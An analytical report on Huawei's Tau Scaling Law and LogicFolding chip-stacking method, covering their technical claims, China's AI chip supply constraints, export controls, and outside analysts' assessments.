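# Huawei's LogicFolding and Tau Scaling Law: what they could do for China's supply of AI chips

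## What Huawei announced and what limits China's AI chips

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, telecoms equipment and chips, has proposed judging progress in computing hardware by how long signals and data take to reach their destination, instead of by how small the transistors are. It calls this the Tau Scaling Law, after engineers' usual symbol for a time constant, tau (τ). The best-known technique under the proposal is LogicFolding, which shortens the wires in a logic circuit by splitting it across two or more layers of silicon that are bonded together. Export controls keep Huawei and its Chinese manufacturers from buying the machines that print the finest transistors. A way to improve chips without those machines would matter a good deal to China, especially for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI accelerators (processors built to train and run AI models). So far Huawei has used LogicFolding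 only in a phone chip, and it expects the first Ascend chip to use it around 2030.

### The announcement and the papers behind it

He Tingbo presented both ideas on 25 May 2026 in Shanghai, in a keynote at ISCAS, an IEEE circuits conference. She is president of Huawei's semiconductor business and chairs its Scientist Committee, according to Zhang (2026), in *Huawei Proposes Tau Scaling Law to Replace Moore's Law in Chip Industry*. In a statement the same day, Huawei (2026) said its engineers try to cut delay at four levels. They reduce the resistance and capacitance of transistors and their wiring at the device level, and use LogicFolding at the circuit level. They design software, architecture and silicon together at the chip level, and connect whole systems with UnifiedBus, a protocol that lets many processors address one shared memory. Huawei also said that it had designed and mass-produced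 381 chips on this principle in six years, and that by 2031 its high-end chips would have a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process.

Bloomberg's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) described that last promise as Huawei making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, three years after TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, plans to make its own. Huawei's own wording is weaker, since a chip with several layers can fit more transistors into each square millimetre without making any of them smaller. Shares in SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, rose more than 18% after the speech. Kitty Fok of the research firm IDC China told Bloomberg that the law sums up trends already under way in the industry, though Huawei seems to be the first company to try to make a coherent theory of them.

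On an ordinary chip, all the transistors lie in one plane, with layers of metal wiring above them. A signal must travel from one storage element to the next within one clock cycle, so the slowest such path limits the chip's speed, and much of the delay on that path comes from the wire. LogicFolding places the gates of a slow path on two layers, so that a connection that used to run sideways across the chip can go straight up. The transistors stay the same size. Other companies already stack silicon, but they mostly put one complete block on top of another, as AMD does with its cache memory, whereas Huawei splits a single block between two layers.

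*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) is the main document. Its only author posted it on the day of the speech to ChinaXiv, the preprint server of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Her only affiliation is Huawei, so the paper is a company's account of its own products. The server marked it as awaiting review, so no referee had approved its numbers when it appeared.

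ChinaXiv's page on the series, He (2026), *“韬(τ)定律”实现半导体领域新突破* (roughly, "the Tau Law makes a new breakthrough in semiconductors"), dates a revision to 3 July. ChinaXiv's summary of the revision mentions bonding geometry, production data for the coming Kirin phone processor, and later plans for Kirin and Ascend. The May text had already given a date of around 2030 for Ascend. According to techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*, much of the new material was a comparison with the previous flagship, the Kirin 9030 Pro.

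On 4 September He Tingbo posted a second paper, "Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?", to answer the objection that stacked logic will overheat. Her evidence is again from Kirin, this time power and temperature data for its main processor, graphics unit and AI unit. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) summarised the result as about 55% more density with lower power at comparable performance.

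Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reported that three days later, on 7 September, Huawei launched the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. Its Kirin 9050 Pro is the first high-performance processor to use logic folding, and is apparently the chip that the papers call "Kirin 2026". Chu's *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026) reported that Huawei launched its mainstream Mate 90 phones on 1 October and described all their processors as Tau chips. Of the three main models, only the Pro Max, at 9,499 yuan, has the Kirin 9050 Pro, while the cheaper two use the Kirin 9030 and 9035. Huawei's "Tau chip" label therefore includes chips that don't use folding. The 381 chips are in this group, because Huawei's statement in May called the autumn Kirins the first to adopt LogicFolding.

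### What an AI chip is made of

"Chip" can mean either a die or a package. A die is one piece of silicon, cut from a round wafer. A package is the finished device, which may hold several dies. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is made of memory dies and sits right beside the logic dies because thousands of very fine wires have to connect them. A single logic die cannot exceed roughly 850 mm², according to a study of Huawei's prospects by the research group Epoch AI, so designers add more dies to a package when they want it to do more arithmetic.

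A process node, such as "7 nm", is a generation of chip manufacturing. The number is a label and doesn't measure anything on the chip, so transistor density is more informative. SMIC's best process in volume production, N+3, is a 7 nm-class process that fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, by Epoch AI's figures; the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin generation fits about 224 million.

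The difference comes largely from lithography, the step in which a machine prints the circuit pattern with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, use a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The most advanced of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm. China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC prints fine features with DUV by patterning the same layer several times. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

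Yield, the share of dies that work, falls as a result, especially for big dies. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random with density D, and a die of area A has none with probability e^(−DA). With an illustrative D of 0.2 per square centimetre, 45% of 400 mm² dies would work, compared with 26% of 665 mm² dies. The logic dies in Huawei's current Ascend 950 and its predecessor, the 910C, are about those sizes, respectively. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei moved to smaller dies, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and the 950 depends far more on SMIC.

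Folding also requires hybrid bonding, in which a manufacturer presses two pieces of silicon together so that their copper pads fuse without solder. The pads can be tiny and very close together. B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University, quoted by techsoda, estimates that hybrid bonding raises the number of connection points on a four-square-centimetre chip from about 12,000 to over a million.

What a chip needs also depends on whether it is used for training or inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers over a huge body of data. For a frontier model, this takes tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one slow link can leave many of them idle. Inference means running the finished model, and much smaller groups of chips can do it. The system first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires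 moving a lot of data to and from memory. Huawei sells a version of the Ascend 950 for each stage. Training on Ascend chips has gone less well. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

### Why the supply is short

The computing power that a country or a company can really use is a product of three things:

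**usable compute = number of chips × peak performance per chip × utilisation**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak performance that a real workload achieves, so the equation is true by definition. It is still useful to separate the three factors, because a loss in one can cancel a large gain in another, and because China is behind on all three.

Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak speed of about one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. At 4-bit precision it reaches 2 quadrillion, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for the B300, a current Nvidia chip. Lower transistor density is only one reason for the gap, along with die area, clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units, but it is the one that export controls keep China from fixing. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

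Memory is currently the main limit on the number of chips. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM. In Epoch AI's model, about one in six of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 has Chinese HBM, and half of all the Ascends made that year use a slower kind of memory, which is why Huawei sells that version for processing prompts.

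Utilisation is harder to measure because Huawei publishes little relevant data. Its programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and Epoch AI infers from this that Ascend chips in use fall further behind Nvidia's than their specifications suggest. The first two factors alone, a quarter as many chips with about a seventh of the performance each, put Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's.

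### Which foreign chips China can buy

Imports could fill part of the gap. The US bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press, 2026). The notable exception to US restrictions is Nvidia's H200, an older chip that has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. Since January 2026 the US government has considered H200 licences case by case, with a 25% tariff as the chips pass through the United States, and it has approved ten Chinese buyers, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

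The US has licensed large sales of AI chips to China. A House of Representatives committee published the licence records on 19 November, and AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they cover 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If most of these were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire production this year.

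Few of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached the mainland. Beijing has held them back because it wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. In August the Chinese authorities let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent under individual import permits, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips in the H200 family to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

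In early December 2026, a Chinese company can legally buy an H200 if both governments approve the sale, but Nvidia is not shipping any. Kress spoke only for Nvidia, while the licence records also cover AMD.

Renting has become harder too. A US rule in force since 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run uses, based on the processing-performance figure in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

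### What each part of Huawei's plan is for

LogicFolding is meant to raise peak performance per chip. More transistors in the same footprint leave room for more arithmetic units, and shorter wires allow a faster clock or lower power. According to He Tingbo's paper, however, Ascend chips will rely on more familiar methods until about 2030, mainly several dies side by side in one package and coarser kinds of stacking.

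The networking parts of the plan are meant to improve chip utilisation. Unified Bus replaces the separate protocols used within and between racks with a single one. Hi-ONE is an optical module that sits close to the processor and carries its traffic over distances too long for copper. Huawei uses both to build what it calls SuperPoDs, groups of up to 8,192 Ascend chips on one fast network. A SuperPoD lets more chips work on the same job but doesn't increase China's supply of chips.

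3D Folding, the wider scheme for the 2030s, affects two of the factors. It would raise peak performance by adding arithmetic units to the die, and it would keep utilisation from collapsing by supplying data faster, since the units would otherwise sit idle. To do this, Huawei wants to move memory, power supply and optical links from the edges of the processor to its upper and lower surfaces.

Nothing in the plan directly raises the number of chips, which depends on SMIC's wafers, CXMT's memory and the yields of both. Folding could even lower that number, because a two-layer chip takes twice as much processed silicon as a flat one with the same footprint. If the supply of wafers is fixed, making fewer chips would offset some of the gain in performance per chip. This matters less while memory is scarcer than logic, as Epoch AI judges it to be now, because a stronger processor gets more work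 out of each stack of HBM.

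## Huawei's argument that the method suits AI computing

Huawei expects tau scaling to do more for AI than for phones, because an AI system has far more places where data has to wait. A phone's main chip is nearly the whole computer, while an AI cluster has thousands of chips that must work as one machine, and each constantly needs data from its own memory or from another chip. He Tingbo argues that the principle also works in data centres, provided engineers apply it to the whole system and not just inside each accelerator.

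### Delay at four levels

She begins with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In her reading, what users gained from it was always time. Smaller transistors switched faster, and denser chips gave signals shorter distances to cover. If so, engineers can aim at shorter delays directly, and shrinking the transistor is only one way to get them. She writes the total delay as a function of four others:

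**τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)**

The transistor term is the time one transistor takes to switch, measured in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The circuit term is the time a signal takes to travel along a wire, which depends on the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Both increase with length, so halving the length of a plain wire cuts its delay to about a quarter. The chip term covers calculation and trips to memory. The system term covers messages between chips and the time chips spend waiting for each other. A whole data-centre job can take seconds. Each level's delay consists of the delays below it plus any overhead it adds.

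A common unit is useful because it lets specialists at different levels make trade-offs with each other. Huawei's optical module, Hi-ONE, leaves out a signal processor that uses a lot of power, so it makes more transmission errors, but Huawei designed the Unified Bus protocol to tolerate them. An engineer who considered only the quality of the optical link would have rejected this design.

But the formula can't predict anything yet, because He Tingbo doesn't specify f. The effect of speeding up one part of the system depends on the workload. Suppose that in each step of a training run the chips calculate for 70 milliseconds and then wait 30 milliseconds for data from other chips. Circuits that run 13% faster would cut the step from 100 milliseconds to 92, and a network ten times as fast would cut it to 73. If the chips instead exchanged data while they calculated, the step would take 70 milliseconds,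 and a faster network wouldn't shorten it.

Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) reports that He Tingbo said in her keynote that training systems put throughput first and overlap communication with computation, while inference systems need low latency and quick output. Huawei's argument for shorter delays therefore fits inference better, though training would also gain something because the overlap is never perfect. China Daily's *Tau Scaling Law to rewrite rules for chip performance growth* (2026) reports that Liao Heng, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, made a related point about the whole AI industry, comparing it to an 18-storey pagoda, from raw materials up to applications, in which the weakest storey limits all the others.

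### The yearly factors

Progress under the law follows a simple rule:

**τ(n+1) = τ(n) / α**

Here n is the generation number, and α is the factor by which the delay falls from one generation to the next. He Tingbo says that α depends on the application, and she gives yearly values for three applications. The same paper has a separate projection that "hardware integration" in AI systems will grow more than 100-fold between 2026 and 2035. The table shows the yearly values compounded over the same nine years, and the yearly rate implied by the 100-fold projection.

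| | Factor per year | After nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | about 1.3 | about 11 |
| Self-driving vehicles and similar systems | about 1.5 | about 38 |
| AI, at the upper limit | 10 | 1 billion |
| AI "hardware integration" | about 1.67 | 100 |

The billionfold improvement makes more sense as a forecast of throughput, meaning the average time an entire system takes per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which language models write). It can't be a forecast of how long one user waits, because a system that now takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token would have to take 20 picoseconds in 2035, a small fraction of one clock cycle on any chip Huawei has planned. But throughput also rises when an operator adds chips, improves the software or runs a smaller model, so a tenfold gain wouldn't show how much the hardware had improved.

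A factor of ten is very high even for throughput, at least if it has to be sustained. He Tingbo puts the growth of total computing power in AI systems at about six orders of magnitude over the past decade. That is roughly fourfold a year, and it includes the growth in the number of chips. The phone factor is also hard to match to a measurement. The clock speeds in her plan for Kirin rise by about 9% a year from 2026 to 2029, not 30%.

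Huawei has softened the claim. ZeR0 (2026) translated the July revision and listed its main changes in *华为何庭波，发表“韬定律”V2论文* (roughly, "Huawei's He Tingbo publishes version 2 of the Tau Law paper"). In May, He Tingbo wrote that production experience indicated the yearly factors, but in July she presented them as what Huawei expects over the next decade. She also applied the factor of 10 to token generation instead of "AI workloads", the term used in May.

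Both changes are improvements. The May paper had no year-by-year AI measurements to support the original wording. However, the new wording claims less about frontier training, because the revised factor covers generating tokens, which is inference, and not training. The abstract of He Tingbo's revision still includes the 100-fold projection.

### Why flat chips run short of edge

The paper's best argument is geometric and doesn't depend on the τ formula. In a typical AI package today, HBM and the circuits for external links line the sides of the logic die, and voltage regulators surround the package, so data and power come in from the sides. If the die is a square with sides of length N, the room for arithmetic units grows with its area, N², but its perimeter grows only with N.

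A die measuring 14 mm on each side has an area of 196 mm² and 56 mm of edge. Doubling the side to 28 mm gives an area of 784 mm², not far below the limit for a single die, and 112 mm of edge. The larger die has room for four times as many arithmetic units but only twice the memory bandwidth, so each unit gets half as much data. He Tingbo concludes that no improvement in transistors can solve this. Smaller transistors would make it worse, because they fit more arithmetic units on the die without adding edge.

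The shortage matters most while a model generates its answer, because that stage depends on memory traffic. While the model processes the prompt, the chip uses each piece of data many times, so the shortage matters less.

Huawei makes the same argument about Nvidia, its main competitor. Liao Heng said in the summer that Nvidia's way of raising performance, with ever larger dies and more HBM around them, must reach a ceiling. He expects the whole semiconductor industry to stagnate when that happens.

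Designers can put that off. The comparison of N² with N assumes that each millimetre of edge carries a fixed amount of data, but newer generations of HBM carry more. Four dies in a square block have twice the outer edge of a single die, while four in a row have two and a half times as much. A long enough row would avoid the problem, but data would have to travel from one end to the other. Power delivery also doesn't depend strictly on edge length, because current flows in sideways through the package but enters the die through contacts all over its underside.

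On its own, LogicFolding would make the shortage of edge worse. A second full layer of arithmetic units doubles the compute but adds no edge, so each unit's share of the bandwidth falls by half. A flat die with twice the area would have 41% more edge, so each unit's share would fall by only 29%. With k layers, compute is proportional to kN² and edge to N. Designers could instead use folding to fit the same number of units into half the footprint, but that would shorten the edge by 29%. An AI chip with folded logic therefore needs a route for data other than its edge.

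### 3D Folding and the hundredfold projection

Huawei's answer is 3D Folding, a plan to supply the die with data and power through its faces. Memory would sit directly on the logic, connected by hybrid bonding. Power would come through the back of the silicon from voltage regulators inside the package, and optical modules would carry the external links. Because the area of a face grows with the square of its side, doubling the side of the die would quadruple both the compute and the supply, so each arithmetic unit would keep its share. A face also has plenty of room for connections. The bonding in the new Kirin provides about half a million per square millimetre, according to He Tingbo's September paper.

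This works for wider chips but not automatically for taller ones. A stack has only two large faces, however many layers of logic it contains, so adding layers would again make the units share a fixed supply, unless Huawei put memory between the layers. Heat also has to leave through these faces. He Tingbo's May paper does not include a layout that divides them among memory, power, optical links and cooling. The optical links are not yet at the stack's surface, since Hi-ONE still needs about 5 cm of electrical wiring to reach the processor.

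All this is for the 2030s. Huawei expects 3D Folding to provide most of the improvement from the release of the first folded Ascend until 2035. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports the same sequence in the July revision.

The 100-fold growth in "hardware integration" is supposed to come from 3D Folding together with Unified Bus and Hi-ONE. He Tingbo doesn't define the term in the May paper or equate it with performance, compute per chip or the number of chips China can make, so the projection isn't a claim that Ascend chips will become 100 times faster. Silicon Semiconductor's account of the keynote uses "hardware integration density", which would make the measure a quantity per unit of area or volume.

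How much the projection implies about Huawei's chips depends on the definition. If the term means the number of transistors in a package, denser chips would provide only a small part of the increase. Huawei's density target for phone chips, more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre by 2031, is about 2.6 times the density of its last flagship chip without folding. Even if Ascend made the same gain, Huawei would still need a factor of almost 40 from larger packages or even more layers. But if the term means the amount of hardware that works as a single machine, Huawei could achieve much of the projected increase by connecting more cabinets, with no folding at all, and the projection would be very weak evidence about the chips themselves.

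### The energy and cost of moving data

He Tingbo bases much of her argument that the method suits AI on two figures, that moving data uses more than 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster and that storing it accounts for more than 70% of the system's cost. The May paper gives no source for either. Its further reading includes a 2014 paper by M. Horowitz on computing's energy problem, but she doesn't connect it to the figures, and it is much older than today's AI clusters. Silicon Semiconductor, reporting on the keynote, called the figures estimates. The July revision repeats both, according to *华为“韬定律”V2版正式发布，在AI算力领域将“大展拳脚”* (2026), a report in Guangzhou's Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报).

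It is also unclear what counts as moving data. Signals travel along wires inside a die, between a die and its memory, and between cabinets, and Huawei has a different remedy for each. LogicFolding shortens wires inside the die but does nothing for a cable between cabinets. Without a breakdown of the 80%, readers cannot tell how much energy each remedy could save.

In September, He (2026) gave the same percentage for a module of a phone chip. In *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, she compared a chip to an office worker who spends more energy on the commute than at the desk. She wrote that moving data takes more than 80% of the module's energy, and she repeated the figure for AI clusters. Data movement quite plausibly dominates in both, but a phone chip has no network switches or optical links, so measurements on a phone can't confirm the figure for a cluster.

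If data movement does use 80% of a cluster's energy, that also limits what Huawei can gain. Halving the energy for data movement would cut the cluster's total by 40%. Even if moving data took no energy, the other 20% would remain, so the cluster could do at most five times as much work with the same energy. Huawei could make that large gain only once, and it is far smaller than a factor of 10 every year.

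He Tingbo concludes from the two figures that shortening the time data spends in transit is at least as important as shortening calculation time. This doesn't follow, because a transfer can use a lot of energy without causing any delay if the chip keeps calculating in the meantime. To support the conclusion, Huawei would have to publish how long its chips wait for data in real workloads.

Processors and memory have been separate businesses since the 1980s, and she expects AI to push them back together, with memory and packaging companies gaining influence. She admits that nobody has settled how the two sides would share the profits. This shift is awkward for Huawei, because memory is its worst shortage. In 3D Folding, memory bandwidth has to grow as fast as compute, and Huawei would need memory dies that can be bonded directly to logic.

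### Limits that Huawei concedes

He Tingbo is fairly open about the idea's weaknesses, mainly that it doesn't limit energy use. She writes that tau scaling is "a time law, not a joule law" (a joule is a unit of energy). A cluster that ran ten times faster on ten times the power would satisfy the law but overload the grid. She therefore wants an "energy companion" that would include optical links, power delivery through the back of the chip, and deliberately giving up some speed to save power. In September she wrote that the test of the next decade will be how little power folded chips use, rather than how fast they run.

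Shorter wires leave spare time in each clock cycle, which engineers can use to run the clock faster or lower the voltage. Using all of it for a faster clock may well increase the chip's power use. Lowering the voltage instead saves a lot of power, because switching power falls with the square of the voltage. A 10% cut in voltage reduces switching power by about 19%.

AI arithmetic is easier to split up than ordinary computing, so designers can use more units and run each slowly at a low voltage, which saves power. In the new Kirin, the AI unit needs 66% less power than its predecessor for the same output, while the main processor's performance core, whose work is harder to divide, needs 41% less. An Ascend chip's work is also easy to divide, so the AI unit's result is probably the best evidence in Huawei's papers that folding could suit AI. However, part of the saving came from adding cores,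 which take up silicon.

Heat is more of a problem for AI chips than for phone chips. In the July revision, He Tingbo added that the Kirin's designers avoided folding high-power circuits and kept the hottest blocks apart, according to ZeR0's translation. An AI accelerator consists largely of high-power circuits, so the same precautions would leave much less of it to fold.

Each vertical connection adds some resistance and capacitance, and those that pass through the silicon take up space that could have held logic. He Tingbo says that a further layer is worth adding only if its extra area and shorter wires save more time than the vertical connections add. She judges that folding already meets this condition for the slowest paths in phone chips and for memory. She makes no such claim for the logic in AI accelerators, and she notes that whether folding helps depends on the workload.

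Manufacturing also makes folding difficult, because the two halves of a folded circuit come from different wafers, often from different batches. Their transistors can differ in speed much more than transistors on the same wafer. The clock signal has to suit both halves, so designers need spare circuits and some way to adjust the timing after manufacture. They also need design software that treats several layers as one chip. In her September paper, He Tingbo expected Huawei to need another three to five years of work on these problems, and on finer bonding, warped wafers and alignment, before it could use folding more widely. That would be between 2029 and 2031, and Huawei plans its first folded Ascend for about 2030.

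## How outside analysts disagree about the announcement

Analysts disagree about how much of Huawei's version of logic stacking is new, whether it will reach AI chips soon enough to matter, and what it means for US export controls. Few of those who commented on the announcement doubt that stacking logic can work. Many of the most quoted opinions date from the first three weeks after the speech, when nobody could buy a folded chip. He Tingbo's paper already gave a date of around 2030 for the first folded Ascend, but early coverage focused mostly on Huawei's promise of a 1.4 nm equivalent in 2031, and some of it misreported that promise.

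### What early reports got wrong

Huawei promised only a density equivalent to that of 1.4 nm chips, but on the day of the speech Bloomberg called TSMC's 1.4 nm chips "the same product" as the ones Huawei was planning. Epoch AI says the transistors in Huawei's stack would still be 5–7 nm-class devices, and that the chip would be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than a flat 1.4 nm chip. Bloomberg also said that mass-producing 1.4 nm chips would defy the industry's belief that chips at 5 nm and below need EUV. Stacking doesn't require finer printing, so it doesn't test that belief.

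Other reports described Huawei's density target as a performance target. Caixin's *Huawei’s Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026) said Huawei would match the performance of the leading 1.4 nm chips by 2031, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jensen Huang Calls Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law a Breakthrough* (2026) repeated similar wording from the South China Morning Post. Another story from that newspaper, republished as The Star's *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (2026), correctly described the target as an equivalent transistor density. The difference matters because a chip's speed also depends on how fast each transistor switches and how much power the chip can use, and a second layer does not by itself improve either.

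Huawei added to the confusion when Liao Heng said, according to The Star, that by 2035 the performance of a single chip module would rise 100-fold and that of a whole system 1,000-fold. This is a much stronger claim than the paper's projection for "hardware integration". But a "module" could hold many more dies than today's packages, so his claim doesn't mean that each die would become 100 times faster.

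Two further errors made Huawei's AI chips look more advanced than they are. Futurum's *Does Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law Challenge the Logic Leadership* described LogicFolding and UnifiedBus as both debuting in the new Kirin and the Ascend line. UnifiedBus connects Ascend chips, but none of them uses LogicFolding yet. He Hui of the research firm Omdia told the South China Morning Post that Nvidia was probably the company most worried by the news, since Chinese chips had almost caught up with its H200. But the Ascend 950 has only about half the H200's peak computing speed, and her comparison was about chips that Huawei makes without LogicFolding.

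### Known engineering under a new name

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the most quoted response, to reporters in Taipei on 28 May. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that he called the law "a breakthrough for Huawei" and the technology very good, but saw no threat to TSMC, which he said had already had the technology for ten years. According to TrendForce, he said that stacking and hybrid bonding can double, triple or even quadruple the number of transistors without shrinking them. He therefore accepted Huawei's main technical claim, but objected that the method gives Huawei no lead over a company that already has it and can also make better transistors.

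Whether TSMC has had the same technology depends on what one compares. CGTN objected that TSMC joins finished chips, while Huawei redesigns the inside of a single one. The distinction is sound, although CGTN is a state broadcaster with reason to flatter Huawei. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), from the American chip research firm SemiAnalysis, draws a similar contrast between Huawei's method and AMD's stacked chips. Huang's "ten years" is fair for bonding, but less clearly so for splitting a block. The difference may not matter much commercially, since TSMC could presumably learn Huawei's method if a customer wanted it.

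Huang also had an interest in the answer, because Nvidia buys its chips from TSMC and competes with Huawei. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that he was speaking after a dinner with Taiwanese technology leaders and said the island's chip industry was a decade ahead of its competitors. Before Huawei's announcement, he had said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, so neither is good evidence of the size of the gap.

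G. Dan Hutcheson, vice chair of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights, was blunter, writing in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* that there was "little new here" and that Huawei had simply given advanced packaging another name. The industry already sells stacked memory, called HBM, and he mentioned IBM and imec, a Belgian research centre, in connection with stacked logic. In his view, these ideas have been around for five decades and have made little headway because of cost and heat.

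That history is a reason to doubt LogicFolding, but a weaker one for Huawei than for its rivals. For most of those decades, chipmakers could get more transistors by shrinking them, which was usually cheaper than stacking, but Huawei no longer has that choice. Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) made the related point that US controls pushed Huawei onto this path about a decade before other companies, and that those companies will eventually meet the same physical limits. Hutcheson was less dismissive of China's design software. He didn't know how far the companies making it had come, but thought they could become a major disruptive force.

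Analysts can also consider the law unoriginal and still think it important. Brady Wang of Counterpoint Research said that companies around the world had long designed circuits and manufacturing processes together, as Huawei does, according to The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows* (2026). Shengyi Zhang of Sinolytics, a consultancy on China, called the law a strategic rebranding and not a technical breakthrough in *Huawei’s Tau Scaling Law reframes packaging-led scaling as China’s post-sanctions roadmap* (2026), but expected that it could reshape supply chains and future export restrictions. Huawei doesn't need an original idea to make better chips, so we can infer little from this first dispute about the supply of AI computing power.

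### Real progress that comes too late to close the gap

Epoch AI takes LogicFolding more seriously than Huang or Hutcheson does and calls it critical to Huawei's long-term success, but still expects Huawei to remain well behind Nvidia through 2030. The 2030 date for Ascend is central to its argument. Epoch AI's report appeared after most of the early comments (it uses density figures that SemiAnalysis published in mid-June).

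A designer can make a chip more powerful by packing transistors more densely, enlarging the dies, putting more dies in a package or stacking them, and these gains multiply. Nvidia can use all four methods, while export controls keep Huawei well behind on the first. If both companies stack two layers, both get the same doubling, so Huawei's relative position doesn't improve. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to start stacking logic about two years before the first folded Ascend. Until that chip arrives, Huawei must rely on larger packages, and Nvidia's packages are growing too. Huawei could therefore still be behind even if it meets every date in its plan.

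The forecast covers this decade, and Epoch AI says it could eventually be overturned if Huawei became better than Nvidia at stacking, improved its software enough to close the gap in utilisation, gained access to a leading manufacturing process, and greatly expanded production. Epoch AI thinks the software could plausibly improve this much, because Chinese AI labs are short of computing power and so have a strong reason to find and report weak points in it, much as Nvidia's big customers have done for years.

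SemiAnalysis reaches a similar conclusion about the manufacturing gap. The STEEL report says China is not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC. It also objects to how Huawei counts density, which includes every layer of a stack, because by the same method a 2026 AMD chip would already be well ahead of Huawei's 2031 target.

Some analysts doubted that Huawei could extend the method. ICwise, a Shanghai research firm, warned that folding concentrates heat several times over and that good yields would be extremely hard to reach with three or four layers, according to The Next Web. Phelix Lee of Morningstar thought other companies might struggle to copy Huawei, which controls much more of its own design and production chain than most. If he is right, LogicFolding would do little for China's other AI chip designers, even if it worked well for Ascend.

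### Whether it weakens export controls

The case for controlling EUV machines is that China can't print dense transistors without them, and can't make competitive AI chips without such transistors. LogicFolding could undermine the second claim because it offers another way to achieve density.

Several early commentators thought the announcement had already changed the balance of power. Gary Ng of the investment bank Natixis told the South China Morning Post that Washington would have less leverage as China became more self-sufficient, though he cautioned that the law was still unproven in practice. Lin Qingyuan of the research firm Bernstein called it "another DeepSeek moment", after the Chinese lab whose efficient models had encouraged China to invest in AI. Lin argued that investors would be confident enough to put more money into Chinese chipmaking, which could help the industry even if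 folding disappointed. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research saw the announcement as a message to foreign governments and companies that they could either cooperate and share in the benefits or face a rival Chinese ecosystem that might take their markets.

B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University made the most technical version of the argument in July, after He Tingbo had revised her paper. Yang told techsoda, a newsletter on the Asian chip industry, that Huawei had chosen to bond whole wafers together because the machines for this are easier to buy than those that place single dies on a wafer. China's state chip fund is also paying for domestic substitutes. Controls on lithography would then matter less, because the improvement would come from a step they don't cover. But Yang said packaging would become a viable alternative for AI systems only if Huawei could go from two layers to many, which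 ICwise considers difficult.

Chinese engineers and state media made a broader claim. Zhou Jianjun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told a state newspaper that chipmaking need not "rely excessively" on the most advanced lithography. But according to the same article, *Tau Scaling Law* (Wang, 2026), the method needs further validation in different uses and with existing design software. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, compared the struggle against sanctions to the Long March, the retreat that saved the party's forces in the 1930s. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, thanked the United States for forcing China to build up its own industry.

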